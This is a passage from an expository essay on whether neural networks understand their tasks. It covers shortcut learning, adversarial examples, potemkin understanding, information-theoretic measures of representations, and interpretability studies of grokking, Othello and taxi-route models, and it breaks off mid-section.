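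Newer models show signs of using shortcuts. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to draw inferences from metaphors more accurately when the two sentences they were given shared more words. *BrainBench* (2026) sets many types of trick question. On those that depend on an unstated physical constraint, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 73% of the time. Stronger models have appeared since, and a person might also fall for some of the tricks.

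### Adversarial examples

Some features that people don't notice predict the right answer well. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

An attacker can make one with much the same calculation that trains the network. Instead of working out how the loss changes with each parameter, the attacker works out how it changes with each dot in the picture, and then moves every dot a little in the direction that raises the loss:

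x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here *ε* is the amount by which the attacker changes each dot. The changes are tiny, but they add up. Suppose a classifier computes a single weighted sum of 4,096 dots, with every weight either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each dot by 0.01 can move the sum by 4,096 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 2. If the sum is converted to a probability in the usual way, that is enough to lower the estimated probability of a cat from 0.88 to 0.49.

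In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether these changes exploit flaws in a network or features that really do predict the answer. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, although people would still see a dog, and then labelled it "cat". They built a whole training set this way. In one version they chose the false labels at random, so nothing people could see in a picture helped predict its label. A new network trained on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It could only have learned this from the invisible changes, so those changes must have included features that also go with cats in ordinary photographs.

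Preetum Nakkiran soon showed that this isn't true of all adversarial examples by constructing some from which a new network learned nothing useful. Since both kinds exist, an attack's success isn't enough to show which kind it used.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether the useful features are real patterns that scientists could investigate or artefacts of the way deep networks process pictures. Ilyas and colleagues found that the features helped another network classify unaltered photographs, which counts against the idea that they are quirks of one network. But those photographs came from the same source as the originals, so the features might result from how the pictures were collected or compressed. Testing the network on photographs from elsewhere would help to settle this. An artefact can also be informative once people know its cause. For example, a siren's pitch drops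 as an ambulance passes, even though the siren itself doesn't change, and people can use the drop to work out the ambulance's speed.

If the features are real, a network that uses them has found something people missed. That would be an achievement and might help scientists, but it would be weak evidence that the network understands how to identify cats. Someone who understands that task doesn't change their answer when each pixel in a picture gets 1% lighter or darker.

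### Potemkin understanding

A test can be free of known shortcuts and still be a poor test for machines. Mancoridis and colleagues put their argument about human exams into a simple formal model. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* for which the following is true:

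if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose everyone holds one of three views about haiku: that the lines have five, seven and five syllables, that they have five, eight and five, or that any three lines will do. Asking whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku then identifies the people with the correct view, because only they will say no. But a machine might have a fourth interpretation, that a haiku must have the right syllables and must not mention winter. It would pass the test and then reject valid haiku about winter. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of the Russian legend.

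Their condition for using keystones on machines is stricter than necessary. It requires machines and people to have the same possible interpretations, but a human exam would also work if machines had only some of the human misunderstandings, or if its questions happened to expose the misunderstandings particular to machines.

When models had defined a concept correctly, their results at classifying, generating and editing examples of it still varied a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to generate a suitable example of such a concept 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time. Gemini 2.0 failed every time in game theory but only 18% of the time with psychological biases. Some of the game-theory failures may have been arithmetic errors, because the instructions could require a payoff table with no repeated numbers in which a player's best strategy is to choose at random with set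 probabilities.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether nine models gave consistent answers. They asked each model for examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each was an example. The answers conflicted about 11% of the time, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A consistent misunderstanding wouldn't produce these conflicts, so GPT-4o's failures weren't just the result of learning a slightly wrong concept.

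The strongest criticism, from the LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply and the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people who can define a concept misapply it. If many do, a correct definition doesn't reliably show that a person understands the concept either. That would weaken the contrast between models and people, but the definitions would still be poor evidence that these models could apply the concepts.

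The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. The study scales its classification error rates so that guessing scores 1, so its reported 0.55 means the models were wrong about 27% of the time. But the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the study hadn't doubled, so the post's figure of 20% for those tasks should be 40%. The conference version gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, though its figures for the seven models average about 0.55.

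Other researchers have since compared the mistakes of newer models with those of people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) does this for vision models with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here *c_obs* is how often the model and people are both right or both wrong on the same item, and *c_exp* is how often this would happen by chance. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Agreement on 84% of items then gives a κ of 0.5. On pictures of silhouettes, a model's accuracy poorly predicted how closely its answers matched people's.

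*CogGym* (2026), by contrast, found that the more accurate Gemini 3.1 Pro was relative to people, the more its responses resembled theirs. The correlation was 0.72 across the 11 of the paper's 258 psychology experiments with reported accuracy, but with so few experiments, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.19. Whether a model errs as people do seems to depend on the task, so anyone who gives a human exam to a machine needs to check whether it does so on that exam.

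### When a failure doesn't show a lack of understanding

People use shortcuts too. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some readers say that Jerry played the violin. On HANS, McCoy and colleagues found that people recruited online scored 76% and linguists 97%. But the online participants did about equally well whether the shortcuts gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so they probably weren't relying on them. The comparison favours people in one respect, because McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 participants for missing at least one very easy control question, and models aren't screened for carelessness in this way.

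In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish competence (what a system knows or can do) from performance (what it shows in a particular test). Someone who has forgotten their reading glasses may fail an exam on a subject they understand. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had earlier shown people adversarial images and found that they could guess which labels a machine had given much better than chance. Some of the apparent difference between people and machines had come from asking them different questions, since a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and a person is free to call a picture "static".

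The distinction could explain some recent failures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets visual tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. A model may understand what a region is and still fail because the way it processes images loses the detail it needs.

But the same reply could excuse any failure, so it needs evidence of the hidden competence. One kind of evidence is success when the test is made easier in a way that is irrelevant to that competence. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) studies models that can say what someone believes but often fail to use that knowledge. On one set of multi-step questions, adding worked examples raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 38% to 66.5% and a Llama model's from 40.9% to 61.5%. In *Can Current Agents Close the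 Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), agents had to discover how circuits work in Minecraft and then build them. The best agent succeeded 26% of the time, and hints about what to investigate roughly doubled the success rates.

These gains are hard to interpret, because an example or a hint may supply part of the understanding that the test was meant to detect. A hint to find out how quickly a signal fades does more than remove an obstacle to showing that understanding. BERT is a clearer case. Yoav Goldberg had shown that it could handle grammar that depends on telling subjects from objects, so its failures on HANS probably didn't come from an inability to tell them apart. It hadn't learned to use that information to draw inferences. Goldberg's result is good evidence that BERT had some competence in grammar, but a system that can parse a sentence and still get wrong who paid whom hasn't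 understood inference.

Success through a shortcut may also show understanding of a different target from the one being tested. In MNLI, the word-overlap rule is right 89% of the time when it applies, so a model that follows it has learned something true about that collection of sentences. The rats in the maze were similarly good at distinguishing paints. Success in both cases is real, but it may not show understanding of even the narrower target. Neither the model nor the rats should be credited with understanding the target that the test's designers had in mind.

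### Tests that are hard to pass without understanding

Test designers can make a pass stronger evidence of understanding by using matched pairs, which systems without understanding rarely get right. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails that the actor paid the judge, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, though both premises contain the same words. If a model gets credit only for answering both correctly, one that follows the word-overlap rule scores zero, as does one that always says no. A model that guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting each pair right and about a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten in a row.

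Unfamiliar material makes memorised answers less useful. *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)* (2024) tests whether models can draw inferences when a word has an unexpected grammatical role, such as a noun used as a verb, and it includes made-up words. It also tests words in their usual roles, to distinguish difficulty with unusual usage from poor inference in general. GPT-4 was almost perfect throughout, which is better evidence of understanding than the same score on familiar sentences would have been. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) similarly sets physics questions in worlds with different laws. It ran only five trials for each model in each world, too few to support conclusions about the models in general.

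Tests should also ask for several uses of the same concept, because a correct definition predicted so little about the models that Mancoridis and colleagues studied. Even then, a test rules out only the shortcuts its designers thought of, and it becomes weaker once developers can train on similar examples. After BERT reached 100% on HANS, long comparisons that other researchers had written for a different test showed how little of the improvement carried over.

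## Measuring relevance and structure in internal representations

Examining a network's hidden layers might reveal shortcuts that behavioural tests miss, because a network that detects sofas should retain different information than one that detects cats, even when both give the same answers. This is one reason for Tamir and Shech to look beyond performance. Another is Wilkenfeld's emphasis on how people represent what they understand. Tamir and Shech take most of their measures of relevance and structure from information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another.

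### What a representation keeps

If half of the photographs in a collection show cats, someone who hasn't seen a photograph is as unsure of its label as of a coin toss. Information theorists call this much uncertainty one bit. In general, the uncertainty, or entropy, of a label *y* is

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If 90% of the photographs showed cats, it would be only about 0.47 bits. Write H(y|h) for the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the representation *h*. The mutual information between the two is the uncertainty that *h* removes:

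I(y;h) = H(y) − H(y|h)

A hidden layer computes *h* from the picture *x*, so *h* can't contain more information about the label than the picture does. The representation is sufficient if it contains just as much. It is minimal if it has the smallest I(x;h) of all sufficient representations, which means it keeps as little other information about the picture as possible. Tamir and Shech use sufficiency to measure whether a layer keeps the relevant information, and minimality to measure whether it keeps only that. A nuisance is something that affects the picture but carries no information about the label. For example, the time of day is a nuisance if cats and other animals appear in the same proportions by day and by night.

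Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed a way to balance sufficiency against minimality in 1999, and Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied it to deep networks in 2015. They called it the information bottleneck. The aim is to find the representation that makes the following cost as small as possible:

H(y|h) + β I(x;h)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the label, and the second is a penalty of *β* for every bit of information the representation keeps about the picture.

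Suppose the input consists of two independent fair bits, one for whether the animal is a cat (the label) and one for whether it is day or night (a nuisance).

| What *h* keeps | Uncertainty left about the label | Bits kept about the input | Cost | Cost at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0 | 2 | 2β | 0.2 |
| Only the label | 0 | 1 | β | 0.1 |
| Only the nuisance | 1 | 1 | 1 + β | 1.1 |
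| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping only the label is cheapest whenever *β* is between 0 and 1. At 0, keeping both bits costs no more, and above 1 it is cheaper to keep nothing. No subtler representation can do better in between. Whatever *h* reveals about the label it also reveals about the input, so I(x;h) is at least as large as I(y;h), and

cost ≥ 1 − I(y;h) + β I(y;h) = 1 − (1 − β) I(y;h)

The right-hand side is smallest when I(y;h) reaches its maximum of one bit, where it equals *β*.

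### Ignoring nuisances

*Information Dropout*, by Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto (2016), describes a method in which some layers multiply their outputs by random noise, and training adds a penalty, weighted by *β*, for letting information through. In one experiment, Achille and Soatto pasted handwritten digits over the photographs in CIFAR-10 and trained a network to classify the photographs, so the digits were irrelevant to the task. They then trained a second network to read the digit from the first network's representation. As they raised *β*, the second network got worse at reading the digits and the first got better at classifying the photographs. In another experiment, each image contained one digit to classify and 21 distractors. Information about the distractors reached the upper layers at low *β* but not at higher *β*.

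A large *β* can hurt performance, as the two-bit example would suggest. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, test error fell as *β* rose, but it increased sharply once *β* was so high that the layers also dropped information about the label.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a more general connection. For any sufficient representation and any nuisance *n*,

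I(h;n) ≤ I(x;h) − I(x;y)

In the two-bit example, I(x;y) is one bit, so a representation that keeps both bits can contain at most one bit about the time of day, and one that keeps only the label can contain none. Achille and Soatto also showed that the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal for some nuisance. A sufficient representation is therefore maximally insensitive to nuisances only if it is minimal.

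These results support Tamir and Shech's claim that researchers can detect whether a network ignores a particular nuisance. But Achille and Soatto knew what to look for, because they had pasted the digits in themselves. Their method helps much less with shortcuts. In the collection of cats on sofas, the sofa is not a nuisance, because it determines the label. A representation that keeps only "sofa" has the same loss, *β*, as one that keeps only "cat". Relevance in this sense depends on the data source just as test error does, so researchers can't use it to distinguish a sofa detector from a cat detector unless they add photographs of cats on lawns. With those photographs, an ordinary test would be enough to expose the sofa detector.

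A second difficulty is that if a network always answers correctly, its answer is itself a sufficient and minimal representation, however the network arrived at it. A program that looked up each picture in a memorised list would get the same perfect score at its output. A good relevance score can therefore provide information beyond accuracy only in the earlier layers, where the quantities are hard to measure.

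### Whether networks compress their inputs

Mutual information between a picture and a hidden layer is often useless as a measure. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that in many ordinary networks it is infinite if the inputs vary continuously, and constant if they come from a finite list. These include networks that use tanh, an activation function that flattens out at −1 and 1. This happens because a layer can preserve details in extremely small differences.

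For instance, a hidden layer might turn the two bits into the single number

h = label + 0.001 × nuisance

The possible values of *h* are 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001, so both bits can still be recovered from *h*, and I(x;h) is 2. It would still be 2 if the nuisance were multiplied by a millionth instead. The network does no rounding, but if a researcher rounds the four values above to the nearest tenth, the measured information drops to one bit. Rounding them to the nearest thousandth gives two bits again.

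In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rounded hidden values in this way for a small tanh network. They reported that during training the hidden layers first gained information about both the input and the label, then slowly lost information about the input while keeping information about the label. They suggested that this second phase, compression, explains why deep networks do well on new cases. If that were right, ordinary training alone would produce Tamir and Shech's second factor, and the factor would be closely tied to reliability.

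In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with the original code and found the same compression. It disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. As weights grow during training, tanh outputs bunch up near −1 and 1, so rounding them leaves little more than one bit per neuron. ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, and its positive outputs keep spreading out. They found the same contrast with a larger network and a different estimation method.

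Compression was also a poor predictor of performance on new cases. Tanh networks that Saxe and colleagues trained on 30% of the data compressed their inputs but still overfitted. Networks with no activation function never compressed their inputs, but did well on new cases in one setting and badly in another.

One of their experiments is more encouraging for Tamir and Shech, who cite it. Of a network's 100 inputs, 30 mattered to the task and 70 were noise. During training, the hidden layer's information about the noise rose at first and then fell, as it should if the network is learning what to ignore. But the layer's total information about the input did not fall, so measuring only I(x;h), the quantity that defines minimality, would not have revealed the improvement.

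Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem of infinite information by building noise into the network. They added a small random amount to the output of every hidden neuron, which erased very fine differences. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that adding noise only during measurement reveals little about the network, whereas this noise was part of how the network worked. A moderate amount of noise barely affected accuracy, raising the number of misread handwritten digits from 50 to 51 out of 10,000.

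Even then, measurement was laborious. For a network with no layer wider than 12 neurons, their theorem required four billion samples to guarantee a fairly rough estimate. They used four million, after checking that more samples didn't change the result.

They found that compression does happen in some noisy networks, because inputs with the same label move closer together in the hidden layers until the noise makes them hard to tell apart. They then trained the same tanh network with a constraint on its weights that kept the neurons away from the flat ends of tanh. Compression almost disappeared, and accuracy on the test data was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. A one-point difference between two tiny networks is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what Saxe and colleagues found. Tamir and Shech accept in a footnote that rounding can mislead, and they rely on studies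 that use other estimates. Using other estimates deals with the measurement problem, but it doesn't show that a network with a lower I(x;h) will be more reliable.

The disagreement continues. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that the compression phase may come from particular activation functions, and that compression and generalisation can each occur without the other. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes learning as memorisation followed by compression, and adds a term to the loss to make networks learn this way.

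A network can discard much of the information in its input without having learned anything. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measure how well they can reconstruct a layer's input from its output, rather than using mutual information. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. In seven of the nine image classifiers they studied, the score fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, excluding layers that process only one image position at a time. But how much a layer lost depended heavily on how far it reduced the number of values in its input, which is largely a matter of design. The difference between trained layers and layers with random weights also varied from one design to another. The score doesn't show whether the lost information was relevant.

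Training a network to discard information can still be worthwhile. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance Extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) reports that a version of the bottleneck that encodes nuisances separately cut the error rate on the most badly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs from 26.5% to 19.5%. This is an improvement in stability under changed conditions, but it doesn't directly measure performance on new tasks, or make I(x;h) a good predictor for networks trained in the usual way.

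### Lists, maps and memorised labels

A street grid illustrates Tamir and Shech's third factor by showing how much a driver with a map gains over one who has memorised lists of directions. Suppose the 20 places are the crossings of four streets running one way and five running the other. The map then has 31 stretches of street between neighbouring crossings. If each of the 380 lists gives a shortest route, the average route covers three stretches, so the lists contain 1,140 stretches in total. Roadworks on one stretch would spoil an average of about 37 lists.

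A network's weights can resemble either driver's memory. Achille and Soatto estimated how much information about the training data the weights store. Fitting completely random labels on CIFAR-10 took about 4.3 extra bits per photograph, a little more than the 3.3 bits needed to specify one label out of ten. The network had to store something new for every case, like the driver with the lists. With the true labels, the information needed to fit the data levelled off as the number of photographs grew, presumably because the same patterns applied to many photographs.

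This measure also tracked reliability fairly well. Networks whose weights stored too little or too much information did badly on test photographs. Achille and Soatto computed only an upper limit on the stored information, and they had to assume a particular kind of noise in the weights. Even so, this is better evidence of a link with reliability than researchers have found for the total information in a hidden layer. The measure might have served Tamir and Shech better than the hidden-layer measures they mostly rely on.

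### Clusters

One of those measures is clustering, the tendency of inputs with the same label to have similar representations. If the representation of a cat image is surrounded by those of many other cat images, a small disturbance is unlikely to make the system label the image a dog.

Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate how clusters form with a single neuron that has to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. During training, the neuron comes to compute roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), and the weight *w* grows. When *w* is 0.1, the outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 are spread fairly evenly, at −0.49, −0.32, −0.13 and 0.07. When *w* is 2, they are −1.00, −1.00, −0.99 and 0.89, so the three inputs that belong together have become almost indistinguishable. In a larger network for reading handwritten digits, the last two layers had begun to separate the digits in this way after one pass through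 the training data.

Clustering is easier to measure than mutual information and doesn't become infinite. But as a sign of understanding, it has the same weakness as a high relevance score. Any accurate classifier has to group images of cats together by the time it gives its answer, and a sofa detector would form equally tidy clusters on the collection where every cat is pictured with a sofa.

### Disentanglement

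Tamir and Shech's other measure of structure is disentanglement, in which a representation uses separate numbers for features that vary separately. Their example is networks that learn, without labels, to compress pictures of chairs into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the pictures from the list. Researchers change one number at a time and look at the rebuilt pictures. In one case, changing a single number rotates the chair, while other numbers control its size, the style of its legs and its backrest.

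To put a figure on this, researchers often use total correlation. For a representation made up of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on,

TC(h) = H(h₁) + H(h₂) + … − H(h)

Total correlation is zero when the numbers are independent of one another. Two independent fair bits have a total correlation of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the second bit copies the first, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Achille and Soatto found that total correlation fell as they raised *β*, so pressure to discard information also made the remaining numbers more independent.

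Independent numbers needn't correspond to separate features, however. Suppose that the chairs' sizes and angles are independent and that each follows a standard bell curve. A network could represent them by

a = (size + angle)/√2 and b = (size − angle)/√2

These two numbers are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve, so their total correlation is zero. But changing *a* alone now alters both the size and the angle of the chair. No one could tell from the pictures alone that size and angle are the real features and *a* and *b* the mixtures, since either pair could have generated the same collection.

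*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is a general problem. Whenever several independent, continuously varying features generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing the data. A method that uses only unlabelled data can't be right about all of them, so it needs a further assumption about which features to look for. The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that leads some networks to the right features, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes. This may have happened with the chairs.

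Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, to see how often this works. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Without labels for the true features, the researchers couldn't reliably pick out the well-disentangled models. Total correlation also depended on which version of the representation they measured. For each number in the representation, these models compute an average from the image and then draw a random value around it. Stronger pressure towards independence lowered the total correlation of the random values but usually raised that of the averages, which researchers normally treat as the representation.

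Other measures use the true features. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap. For each feature, this is the difference between how much information the two most informative numbers in the representation carry about it, as a share of the feature's entropy. If one number carries 90% of the information about size and the next best carries 10%, the gap is 0.8. The mixtures *a* and *b* carry equal amounts of information about size, so their gap is zero, although they score perfectly on total correlation. A disadvantage of the measure is that it requires known features and labels for them, which are feasible to get for computer-generated chairs but much harder for the contents of a newspaper.

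A well-organised representation should let a network learn a new task from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues looked for this benefit and couldn't confirm it, which is perhaps the most awkward result for Tamir and Shech. The models were small and the pictures simple, so better methods might show the benefit, but in these experiments a good score on the third factor, structure, was not evidence of a good score on the first, robustness.

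A mixed representation may still be adequate, since simple addition and subtraction can recover size and angle from *a* and *b*. Measures that give higher scores to networks that use one number per feature partly measure whether a network divides things up as people do. Freeborn argues that deep networks can understand a target while remaining "symbolically misaligned" with it, and a network that used *a* and *b* might be a simple case of this.

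The map is valuable because the driver uses it to find a route. A hidden layer could hold a well-organised map that later layers didn't use, much as BERT had grammatical information that it didn't use on HANS. These scores wouldn't reveal that, so researchers have to trace how the network computes its answer, or alter the representation and see whether the answer changes.

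## Mechanisms found inside networks that perform well

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, step by step, how a trained network computes its answers. They then alter parts of the network to test their explanation. They have succeeded on only a few tasks, most of them simple. In those cases, we can ask directly whether a network that performs well is also organised as we would expect if it understood its task.

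### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, you add two numbers, divide by a fixed number called the modulus, and keep the remainder. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small, one-layer transformer to do this with a modulus of 113. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and tested it on all the others.

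Memorised answers are almost useless for new pairs. As Freeborn points out, 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 have the same answer on a clock, though they don't look alike. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to represent numbers as rotations. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Adding these rotations gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The remainder therefore needs no separate calculation.

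The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct answer. Here the correct answer, 2, scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.87. With a modulus of 113, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, far too close to the correct answer's score of 1.

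The network avoids this problem by doing the same calculation on several circles at once and adding up the scores. Suppose that on a second clock each hour is 150° instead of 30°. The correct answer scores 1 again, for a total of 2, but its neighbours now score −0.87, which brings their totals to 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 0 and 4, with a total of 1 each. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, on which adding 1 means turning through 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full circle. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

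### Checking the algorithm

Researchers can easily see a neat explanation in a mass of numbers even when it is wrong, so Nanda and colleagues looked for several kinds of evidence. They first used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were strong in the network's encoding of its inputs, and its later stages made significant use of only five. Next, they replaced the network's scores with scores calculated from the cosine formula. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the original scores, and the replacement lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The part of the scores that the formula left out was apparently making the network's performance slightly worse.

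Finally, they removed frequencies from the network. Removing the five key ones reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. This is the strongest of the tests because it shows that the network depends on the rotations, while the Fourier analysis alone shows only that they are present.

Nanda and colleagues also used these removals to follow the network through training. It first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies the same kind of network on a wider range of mathematical operations, explains that the general algorithm had formed earlier, but the memorised answers had acted as noise that hampered it. A poor test score shortly before the jump would therefore have been misleading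 evidence that the network had no general rule.

### What weight decay contributed

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. The effect is roughly the same as adding a penalty to the loss:

training loss + λ × (sum of the squared parameters)

Once the network assigns high probability to the correct answer for every training pair, the first term is close to zero and barely changes the network. The second term continues to push the parameters towards smaller values. Storing thousands of separate answers requires larger parameters than the rotation mechanism does, so the memorised answers gradually disappear.

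Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without a penalty of this kind. Freeborn says that a network without one stays in the memorising phase indefinitely. That may be too strong, since Thilak and colleagues argued in 2022 that an instability in training can also produce grokking without any explicit penalty. Freeborn also repeated the experiment with a two-layer network trained on 60% of the pairs. Its test accuracy also jumped late in training, and its scores were concentrated in a few frequencies, as expected if it used the rotation algorithm.

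Other networks reach the same accuracy with different algorithms. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some networks learn what they named the "pizza" algorithm, and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. A perfect score on modular addition is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm that produced it.

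A simple mechanism can also look complicated when researchers analyze it with the wrong tools. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested that their method was much less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance came from using a form of Fourier analysis suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as people once did with logarithm tables.

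For example, modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves 5. The network can therefore multiply two numbers by adding their exponents, which it can do on a circle.

The addition network was highly accurate on new pairs, and it used a compact general rule. It is hard to see how a network could get nearly 9,000 unseen pairs right without one. But the rule covers a very narrow task. The network can't add on a 12-hour clock, because its circles have 113 steps, and Freeborn finds no sign that it grasps arithmetic more generally. A pocket calculator also adds by a compact general rule, so anyone who denies that calculators understand addition will require more than such a rule before saying that a network does.

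### A board the network never saw

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. The network received only lists of moves, not the rules or the board. These lists don't directly show which colour is on each square, because each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

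The network almost always predicted legal moves, even when Li and colleagues trained it without the quarter of all possible games that begin with a certain opening move. So it wasn't just continuing games it had memorised.

Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a separate, smaller model trained to predict some fact, such as the colour of the disc on a certain square, from the numbers in a hidden layer. Probes that could only take a weighted sum of those numbers did badly. More flexible probes made errors on as few as 1.7% of squares. These probes failed on an untrained network, so the information came from training.

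Neel Nanda and other researchers soon found that the simple probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The probes worked almost perfectly when trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Suppose, for example, that the network stores +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Elsewhere it stores +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when the two numbers match and white when they differ. No weighted sum of the two numbers, even with a constant added, is positive whenever they match and negative whenever they differ. The network could therefore have an orderly record of the board that looks disorganised to someone testing for colours with weighted sums.

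To check whether the network used this record of the board, Li and colleagues altered the hidden numbers so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This happened even with boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar positions from training. According to Beckmann and Queloz, researchers have since found very similar board representations in larger and more recent language models trained on Othello.

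The network uses more than its record of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely on this record less in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules work well enough when few empty squares are left. Later work found narrow rules, such as one that updates particular squares only when a move is made to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

The kind of training games also made a difference. Li and colleagues trained one version on randomly generated games and another on championship games. The two looked about equally good when judged by next-move prediction and probes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether each version treated two openings alike when they led to the same position. The version trained on random games mostly did, and the championship version mostly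 didn't. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on them, the first kept playing almost perfectly and the second failed immediately.

This complicates one of Beckmann and Queloz's arguments. They observe that the championship version's predictions depended on squares all over the board, while the other version's depended only on the squares that made a move legal. They take the wider dependence as a sign that the network grasps how the parts of a position relate to each other. But the championship version did badly on Vafa and colleagues' tests. Its sensitivity to distant squares may reflect something about how experts choose moves. If so, it is evidence about the network's grasp of good players' strategy and doesn't show that the network has a coherent grasp of the rules.

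### Good routes from an incoherent map

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, and each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random wandering.

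The networks then planned routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were possible on the real streets. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A probe recovered the taxi's current intersection from that network's hidden layers in 91% of cases, so the network seemed to have learned the map, judging by the tests researchers had used on Othello.

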